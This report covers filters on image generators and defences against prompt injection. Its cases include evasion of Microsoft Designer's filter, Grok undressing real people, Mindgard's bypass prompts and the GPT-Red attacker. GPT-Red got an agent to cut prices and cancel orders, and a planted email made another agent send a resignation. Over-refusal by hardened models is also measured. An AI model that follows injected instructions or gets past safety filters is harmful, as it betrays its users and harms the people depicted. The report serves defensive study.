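Suppose a nurse asks for a drawing that shows patients how to examine their breasts for lumps. A word list may block the request because of a single anatomical term. A prompt classifier that uses the whole sentence has a good chance of recognising the medical purpose. A picture classifier without the prompt may do worse, because it has only a drawing of a naked torso. Even if the nurse is lying about the purpose, a plain anatomical diagram does little harm. The prompt is better evidence than the picture in this case, which is a reason to give the picture classifier the prompt too.

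A nude in the style of a Renaissance painting shows an imaginary person and might resemble a picture in a museum. Blocking a request for one is correct if the provider bans all nudity, but an error if the provider allows nudity in art. Some of the blocks that users blame on a bad filter may therefore result from a strict policy. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in the week of the GPT-4o image launch, describes a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. Such a change turns some correct blocks into errors even if the filter stays the same. It also weakens the case for removing nudity from the generator's training data, since a generator that has never learned to draw a naked body can't draw one for the nurse or the art student either.

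The third user uploads a photo of a real person in ordinary clothes and asks for the same person in swimwear. A word list could not sensibly ban anything in the request, because shops and holiday companies often ask for pictures of swimwear. The finished picture may contain no nudity, so a classifier that looks for sexual images may pass it. Any harm comes from the person being real and not having agreed to the picture. A check has to consider the photo and the request together even to notice that the user is undressing a real person.

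That still doesn't establish consent. One user may have uploaded their own photo to see how a swimsuit would look, and another a photo of a classmate. If the filter has no other information to distinguish the two, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about real and invented approvals applies here too, and blocking 90% of the abusive edits would mean refusing 90% of such shoppers. The provider could look for other evidence, such as whether the face belongs to the account holder, or it could prohibit such edits of real people altogether, which would deny some honest users a feature they wanted.

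## Image filter failures in consumer products and what vendors changed

An image generator may produce a forbidden picture because a user got past a filter, or because the company never set its software to refuse that kind of picture. A company can add a missing rule within days, but a filter that people evade is harder to fix because it must become more accurate and the same people will try to evade the next version. The simplest way to tell which has happened is to check whether a plain request works, since users need special wording only if there is a filter to get past.

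Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Google have all had public image filter failures since 2024. Apple at first avoided part of the problem by not offering realistic pictures, but it dropped that limit in 2026.

### Microsoft Designer in 2024

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one post drew tens of millions of views before X removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members shared ways to make such images with Microsoft Designer, a free design tool that used OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Designer already refused many prompts that named celebrities or openly asked for nudity, so the group had to find wording that the filter would not block.

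Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters. It strengthened its check on prompts anyway, and 404 Media reported that the group's methods then stopped working.

The month before the Swift images appeared, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a weakness in DALL·E 3's safeguards to the company, which referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter. After the images appeared, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not bypass its safety systems.

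In March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about a different problem, in which Designer sometimes added violent or sexualised content that the request had not mentioned. CNBC got similar results. Nobody was evading a filter in these cases, and a stricter check on prompts could not have helped much because the harmful content was not in the prompt. Microsoft responded by blocking several of the terms in CNBC's report, but CNBC found that another everyday request still produced gory pictures. One of the blocked terms was the name of a side in the American abortion debate, so the block would also have stopped someone making an ordinary campaign poster.

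### Grok and photos of real people

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that users could sexualise a photo posted by a stranger and share the result without leaving X. Many users did this, and they could ask for it in plain words.

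So this was mainly a case of a missing rule. xAI's written policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but the software still carried out requests to undress them. In the opinion piece *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI's reasons are still in dispute, but X added a rule against such edits two weeks later, which suggests that it could have had one from the start.

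Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X has not mentioned Grok in any of its three reports so far, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

Three groups estimated what Grok was producing. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. The New York Times (2026) published its own estimate and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

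| Who made the estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

CCDH estimated its total from a sample of 20,000 images. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, from The Decoder, shows that 12,995 of them counted as sexualised, and CCDH applied that proportion to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. With a random sample that large, chance would change the total by only about 30,000 either way.

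CCDH's estimate that Grok created 3 million sexualised images depends heavily on its definition, which covered underwear and swimwear as well as sexual positions and bodily fluids, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may therefore show adults who asked for a picture of themselves. The New York Times' estimate was lower, but it covered fewer days and only women, and the newspaper called it conservative.

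CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less precise. It corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so the true figure could easily lie between 19,000 and 28,000. Even the low end of that range is appalling for 11 days of one product's use. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition of a sexualised image is broader than most legal definitions of abuse material.

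Removing images after publication worked poorly. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images stayed available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts containing them. Checking images before publication would have avoided this.

### How xAI and X restricted Grok

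On January 9, X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could use it to undress someone in an image, and payment details might help to trace them, but it did not make Grok refuse such requests. On January 14, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress real people.

X said its new rule would stop such edits in places where they are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A user elsewhere could presumably still make the picture and post it for a worldwide audience.

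Enforcement was also weak. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter usually can't establish consent, but in these tests users had stated that there was none, so Grok had the information it needed to refuse.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated pictures were still on Grok's platform. Hosting such pictures is a separate failure from generating them, since a company can stop making new ones and still leave the old ones up.

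By July, researchers were also bypassing the filters that Grok did have. The security company Mindgard had found a prompt that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images without explicitly asking for them, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that it also worked on Grok. Adding the missing rule in January could not have prevented this, because a check has to detect a forbidden request before it can apply a rule to it.

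xAI has also gone after a user. In July it sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children that he had generated with Grok, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Lawsuits may deter people who expect the company to identify them, but they come after the harm and leave the product as it was.

### Where the Grok cases stand

The Daily Aus reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Most of the larger cases were still unresolved in early December 2026.

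Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case against X on January 12. On October 14, it narrowed the case to whether X had met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom has made no finding on X's duties to children and may return to them.

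If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. However, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. The same picture could therefore be easier to act against when Grok makes it on X than when a separate app does. The UK's data protection regulator is investigating as well, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

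The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by December 3. An EU ban on AI tools for "nudification" (creating nude images from photos of clothed people) took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs a new ban as much as it needs to enforce the laws it already had.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on November 23. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against the company and reports the allegation that Grok's "spicy mode" produced sexual images of real people, including children, without consent. xAI had promoted that mode for making edgier material. If the allegation is correct, part of the problem was a product decision to permit sexual content.

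Both suits rely on state consumer protection law (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). The states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. According to Popular AI, Oregon also claims that releasing Grok without adequate protections itself violated the state's trade practices law. A court that accepted this argument could hold a company liable for a missing filter even if the company had never promised one.

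Private plaintiffs have sued too. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, describes claims that Grok created naked images from photos taken of the plaintiffs when they were children.

### OpenAI's layers and their results

OpenAI has published more about its checks than xAI had made public when Grok's editing feature appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI described how a request to ChatGPT Images 2.5 passes through them:

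1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and photos on their way to the image generator.
3. The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI also monitors use after the fact and sometimes suspends accounts when it detects continuing attempts at biological misuse. Its main addition since April has been a check that analyses uploaded photos and prompts together for signs of a malicious edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card had listed separate checks on the text, uploaded photos and the result. The combined check addresses the kind of edit that Grok allowed.

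OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. The table shows some results for the larger of its two models.

| Type of content | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
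| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The system blocked most sexual requests, but it answered about nine in ten political requests with a picture that broke no rule. The low figure for political images is therefore mostly due to safe answers rather than blocking. The filter was weakest for wrongdoing. Among prompts that did not produce a safe picture, the system blocked 78% of those about wrongdoing and 99% of those about sexual content.

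Some of these percentages represent very few pictures. The figures for sexual content are all multiples of 1/193, so OpenAI probably used 193 prompts and one forbidden picture got through. The previous version's 2.07% would have been four pictures. Similarly, the zero for extremism probably means none out of 39, so the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences between the two versions in forbidden pictures shown was statistically significant, and warns that its automated labels may contain errors. It did not report how often innocent requests were wrongly refused, so readers cannot tell from these results how much the stricter checks hinder ordinary users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for version 2.6.

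These figures all come from a fixed set of prompts, but other people have got past OpenAI's filters by searching for prompts that work. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found in January that it could make ChatGPT generate sexualised images of both fictitious and real people. It told OpenAI on January 28 and published the finding on February 19. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but in June the researchers told the BBC that another method still worked and produced a new image to prove it (bdnews24, 2026).

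Mindgard's June findings also covered the prompt that later worked on Grok. The pictures showed AI-generated adults, including some who were nude and a frightened young woman tied up in a bare room. After enquiries, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. The researchers believed that minor changes to the prompt had been enough to get around an earlier attempt to block it.

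Mindgard sells security testing, so it has an interest in finding failures, but its results show that the filters missed some requests for pictures that OpenAI's rules already prohibited. The results don't measure how often ordinary users receive such pictures.

In October 2026 Ars Technica covered findings by another company, White Circle. Its paper *RISE* (2026) describes automated testing of the safeguards in current image generators. OpenAI's table is based on a fixed set of prompts, so it does not measure resistance to a tester who keeps trying.

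### How much the picture check can catch

Filters that check the finished image also make mistakes. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 images that a classifier should flag, varying the harmless parts of the scene around the forbidden content. Individual classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The classifiers included general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, and similar failures occurred in finished products, including DALL·E 3 and Google's Nano Banana.

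The number of pictures missed depends heavily on which classifier the provider chooses. Of 1,000 pictures like those in Xie and colleagues' collection, the best classifier would miss 41 and the worst 360. But the collection was built to reveal this weakness, so the rates do not apply to the pictures people usually request. OpenAI's picture check also missed some forbidden images in the company's tests of Images 2.0, so a provider cannot rely on this final check alone.

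### Google's safeguards and blocked shops

Google describes its image safeguards in more general terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), published in February, covers the model behind Nano Banana 2. It lists filtering and labelling of training data, tests of content and child safety, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A card for a smaller model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), followed in June. Data filtering and testing take place before release, so they can make a model less likely to draw something harmful but cannot block an individual picture.

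Google also runs a filter during use, and at least one business has found it too strict. In the forum thread *Nano Banana Pro*, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that an image safety filter kept blocking ordinary product pictures. The tool had previously helped the business cut back on photo shoots. We can't tell from one complaint how common the problem is, but it is predictable, because a shop's picture of a model in underwear can look much like an abusive edit.

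Google's checks have also been too lenient. In December 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relayed a WIRED report that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put fully clothed women into bikinis, often without their consent. Users traded prompts and techniques on a Reddit thread that has since disappeared. That they needed techniques suggests the filters stopped at least some direct requests, unlike Grok's feature a few days later. A provider could have blocked more of these edits by banning revealing clothes on real people, but that would also have blocked even more of the lingerie seller's pictures.

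Stricter checks on sexual content are little evidence of stricter checks on other subjects. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated tests from the spring on six image generators. They found the models more willing to create fake election images, and only one company showed real improvement in safety. Such images can get through without anyone evading a filter if the company's policy permits realistic pictures of politicians at invented events. OpenAI's low rate for political images measures compliance with OpenAI's own rules, which may differ from what an election researcher would consider safe.

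### Apple's Image Playground

Apple began with a narrower product. Image Playground, unveiled in June 2024, offered three styles: animation, illustration and sketch, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). Few people would mistake the results for photographs, so the limited styles protected against convincing fakes however a user worded the request, without relying on a filter to detect harmful requests.

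Apple's limit on realistic images did not address humiliation. A cartoon of a classmate can still be cruel or sexual, so Apple needed other content checks. The limit also blocked harmless uses of realistic images, such as a mock-up of a new kitchen. A MacRumors commenter complained that censorship had made the earlier version unusable, though a single comment is weak evidence of overblocking.

In iOS 27, Apple removed this limit by introducing a model that can produce photorealistic pictures. MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* reports that users can include people from their photo library, and can circle or brush over an object in a photo to move or resize it. Developers can offer the same functions in their own apps. Apple has taken on the risk of realistic edits of real people, which caused Grok's failure, although Image Playground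 does not publish its results to a social network by default.

The new model runs on Private Cloud Compute, so Apple can improve a check without waiting for people to update their phones. But the privacy design of those servers presumably prevents Apple from reviewing past requests for patterns of abuse the way OpenAI does. Apple therefore has a greater need for checks that work at the time of the request.

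Apple adds a SynthID watermark to every picture made with the new Image Playground and to photos edited with its AI features. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, hides a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Google and OpenAI also use it. OpenAI combines it with a C2PA label, which can be lost when someone takes a screenshot, while the pixel pattern is more likely to survive.

A SynthID watermark can reveal that a picture is AI-generated if someone checks for it, though an unmarked picture may still come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. The watermark barely affects honest users because it blocks no requests, but it does little to help someone whose photo a stranger has sexualised. In January, Grok's own account posted many of its pictures on X, so viewers already knew that an AI had made them, yet the people in them still suffered.

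Apple has not disclosed whether a classifier examines the finished image, how often its checks stop forbidden requests, or how often they block harmless ones. It also has not said what Image Playground does when a user asks to change the clothes of someone in their photo library, or whether other companies' apps can relax its image checks as they can relax some of its text filters.

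## Defences that make prompt injection less likely to work

A defence against prompt injection has to protect the user from someone else whose text the assistant is reading, often at the user's request, whereas an image filter has to stop the user from getting a forbidden picture. Companies train their models to resist injections, change how outside text looks to the model, and scan the text before the model reads it. These defences can only make attacks succeed less often, because a model can't guarantee that it will keep an outsider's instructions separate from the user's.

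### Training on simulated attacks

Google calls its version of this training "model hardening". Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how the company applied it to Gemini 2.5:

1. An automated attacker writes injections that try to obtain sensitive information, and places them in realistic tasks.
2. Google pairs each injection with the response Gemini should give, which completes the user's request and ignores the injection.
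3. Google trains Gemini further on these pairs, so that the correct response becomes more likely.

Training a model against generated attacks changes the model itself, so every product built on it benefits and no request takes longer. Most of the work happens before release, when Google generates the attacks and retrains the model. Google DeepMind reported that the training lowered the attack success rate without significantly reducing performance on normal tasks, but warned that no model is completely immune.

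A model trained to resist prompt injection may learn the wrong lesson from the attacks in its training data. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied two published training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to the open models Llama 3 and Mistral. They then put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 refused 4.0% of second questions before StruQ training and 90.0% after it. The trained model refused only 6.0% of first questions. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 5% on second questions and from 68% to 60% on first questions.

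According to Li and colleagues, injections in the training data usually come late in the prompt, after the legitimate request, so the model learned to treat late text as suspicious. This scores well on a test made of similar attacks, but it fails when a user asks for two things at once, and it gives no protection against attacks that don't fit the pattern.

Both models are older than those in today's assistants, so the refusal rates probably don't apply to Gemini or ChatGPT. The underlying problem may still apply, since Ye and colleagues also argued that current models resist injections largely by recognising familiar attacks.

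### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI has also trained its models to prioritise instructions according to their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, ranked the system prompt above the user and put tool results at the bottom. From training examples, the model learned to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if any that conflicted weren't there.

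Ideally, a model trained on the rule will also resist attacks that look nothing like its training examples. Wallace and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested types of attack they had left out of the training. However, the training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Ranking instructions by source helps only if the model correctly identifies where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label. It also fails if the software assigns the wrong rank, as when the CoSnitch link passed the attacker's words to Copilot as the user's request. Ranking does little against a false statement of fact, such as the invented refund policy in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, because the statement contains no instruction.

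### Marking outside text and repeating the task

Developers can use a method called spotlighting without retraining the model. It changes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described three forms of it in 2024. The software can put markers at the start and end of the text, insert a marker throughout it, or convert all of it into a different encoding. Developers then use the system prompt to tell the model that text in this form is information and that it should not follow instructions in it. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%.

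Apple recommends spotlighting to app developers in its security session. Spotlighting needs no training, and a developer can add it to an existing app with a few lines of code. The markers use some of the context window, which matters more for Apple's small on-device model than for a cloud model. Encoding all the text separates it most clearly, but less capable models have trouble reading the result.

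Google uses a related method called "security thought reinforcement". According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the software surrounds the content with instructions that remind Gemini to perform the user's task and ignore any hostile instructions. Google applies this step even to material that its classifiers have passed, and Gemini can still withhold its answer then.

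Reminders take little extra computation, since they add only a little text to each request. But the model receives markers and reminders in the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions, and it may give them too little weight. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, spotlighting worked well against basic attacks but much less well against an attacker that adapted to it. A general reminder to ignore instructions in the content could also keep the model from complying when a user has said "do what this note says".

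### Scanning content with classifiers

A classifier checks content before the main model reads it. This gives it one advantage over training, marking and reminders, because the model can't follow an instruction it never receives. In June 2025, Google was rolling out classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Google trained them partly on attacks that outside researchers had reported, and it can update them without changing Gemini.

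The classifier has to read everything, which takes time, and it will sometimes remove harmless material. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, say that most existing guardrails are slow or refuse too much. Classifiers also miss attacks. Microsoft's classifier let the EchoLeak email through because it read like an ordinary request, and Grok's check could not read the encrypted page that Grok later decrypted.

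Li and colleagues measured how often five classifiers raised false alarms on about 4,000 harmless prompts. They then tested 113 other harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, first with those words and then without them.

| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with suspicious words flagged | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
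| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Suspicious words raised false refusals by up to 30 percentage points in tests by Li and colleagues, with the largest effect in ProtectAIv2. That is a serious fault in a filter that people might use on emails about computer security. Li and colleagues conclude that a single such word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure is LakeraGuard's rise from 9.1% to 58.5%, which compares two different sets of prompts. Removing the words from the same prompts lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only about 11 points, so it must have been reacting mostly to something else in them.

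Even a small false-positive rate matters because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found about one injection per 124,000 public web pages. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would flag about 1,240 of them for every hostile one. Their count is a minimum, but false alarms would still outnumber hostile pages if the true number were 100 times higher.

Chen and colleagues propose a detector, AEGIS, that examines the main model's internal activity. They argue that when companies train a model to follow instructions, instructions come to produce a compact pattern inside it that ordinary information does not. AEGIS looks for this pattern at several of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and raises an alarm only if enough layers agree. Suppose it uses *L* layers, each of which wrongly reacts to at most a share β of harmless texts,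 and an alarm requires a share *q* of the layers. The rate of false alarms is then at most

exp(−2*L*(*q* − β)²)

With 10 layers, β at 10% and *q* at 50%, this comes to about 4%, and it shrinks quickly with more layers. The formula assumes that the layers' errors are roughly independent, which is doubtful because each layer works on the output of the one before. Still, in Chen and colleagues' tests, AEGIS gave false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless tasks.

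Chen and colleagues' tests of AEGIS used tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection. A real mailbox would be harder, because it is full of instructions from colleagues and relatives to the user. A detector that looks for instructions has no obvious way to distinguish "please reply by Friday" from an attack. The tests also used eight published attacks with their standard settings, so they did not include an attacker trying to get past AEGIS specifically.

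### How Google and OpenAI update their defences

Training data and classifiers go out of date as attackers find new methods. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google updates the defences in Gmail, Docs and its other office apps:

1. Google collects new attacks. Its red teams act out attacks on realistic users, and automated systems generate and refine attacks in much greater numbers. Outside researchers report others in return for bounties, and Google sometimes invites them to live events to attack features it has not yet released. Staff also follow what other people publish.
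2. Security staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, record its technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it.
3. A system called Simula generates synthetic data, meaning artificial examples, by producing variants of each attack.
4. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and keeps the rest for testing. It also uses the new examples to rewrite the instructions for language models that act as checks, and to harden Gemini.
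5. Google simulates attacks on its apps with the changed defence switched on and then off, and compares the results.

Retraining takes time. Until it is finished, Google can block a newly found attack by changing the settings of its deterministic defences.

Gavish reports that the new process has increased the generation of synthetic training data by 75%, but the resulting gain in protection could be larger or smaller than that. The held-out variants are useful for testing whether a classifier that has learned some versions of an attack can recognise others. However, they come from attacks that Google already knew about, so a good result is weak evidence that the classifier would recognise a new kind of attack.

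OpenAI has automated more of the search for attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas browser agent, which can click and type on websites for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises its draft, and can repeat this several times before settling on a final version.

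OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has more information than a criminal would. The attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and had released it to all Atlas users by December 2025.

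OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions and to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. The advice is sensible but limited, because Llama 3.3 often replied to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test emails even when the user had asked only for a summary.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

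OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker, which OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls one piece of the defender's material, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for both resisting them and completing their original task, so a defender can't do well by refusing the task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

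OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1, an earlier model, in scenarios that differed from GPT-Red's training exercises. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did in 13%. The gap depends partly on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI does not give in its post.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a finished product, an AI agent that Andon Labs had set up to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then used what it had found against the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A criminal with a good enough copy of someone else's assistant could practise in the same way.

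OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks imitated a model's own reasoning, exploiting the confusion over roles that Ye and colleagues had measured. Its success rate had reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1, but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

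OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because a criminal could use it as is. Outsiders can still train their own attackers. OpenAI points out that its attackers improve as the underlying language models do, and the same is presumably true of everyone else's. The company's advantages are its access to the models' reasoning, its computing power and the chance to attack a model before anyone else can, but an outsider needs only one attack that the company has missed.

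### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The usual measure of a defence is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on the attacks as much as on the defence. Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, which makes them easy to repeat and lets a company compare successive versions of a model. Real attackers aren't restricted to the list. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test.

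Google DeepMind found that several defences significantly reduced the success of basic attacks but lost much of their effect once the attacker adapted. These included spotlighting and self-reflection, in which a model is asked to review its own work for signs of an attack. Google DeepMind concluded that testing only with fixed attacks gives a false sense of security.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods adapted to each defence, including automated search and human red-teaming. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

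Nasr and colleagues tested individual defences from research papers, with considerable skill and many attempts. A company combines several defences and can block an account that keeps probing them, so their result doesn't mean that nine in ten attacks on a commercial assistant would succeed. But it is a good reason to give little weight to a low attack success rate if the attacker in the test could not adapt to the defence.

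GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how hard it can be to tell whether a test was adaptive. OpenAI reports that the model failed on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, the attacking model, in settings kept out of the training. The attacker was adaptive in the sense that GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing the response. However, GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so it had not had the same chance to learn from GPT-5.6, and a newly trained attacker might do better.

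A company also has to measure how much useful work a defence prevents, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Li and colleagues' version of Llama 3 would have scored very well in a test that counted only attacks, but it refused nine in ten harmless questions that came second in a prompt. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this problem with general tests of ability and tasks designed to reveal excessive refusals, and reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected.

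### From one attempt to many

A low success rate can still leave an attacker with good odds, because most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If *p* is 0.05%, the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance is about 5% in 100 attempts and about 39% in 1,000.

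Attempts are often not independent, because the result of one gives information about the next. Suppose one email in 100 always fools an assistant and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one of the 100 at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. The formula also overstates the risk if the provider notices early failures and blocks the sender.

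It is too optimistic if the attacker learns from failure, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did by revising its emails.

Real attempts can depart far from the formula, as they did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The news site VentureBeat reported the results from the model's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, 20 of them would have given the attacker a 98% chance of success, and 200 would have made it practically certain. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than others.

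Extra safeguards lowered the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 78.6% to 57.1%. Both percentages are multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the extra safeguards stopped the attacks in three more of them. In a restricted programming environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

If an attacker sends the same email to a million people, and the injection in it has a 1% chance of working on each person's assistant, it will reach 10,000 victims on average, whether or not the results are independent. But assistants that use the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same emails, so the number of victims could be close to zero for most emails and very large for a few.

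### Recent figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

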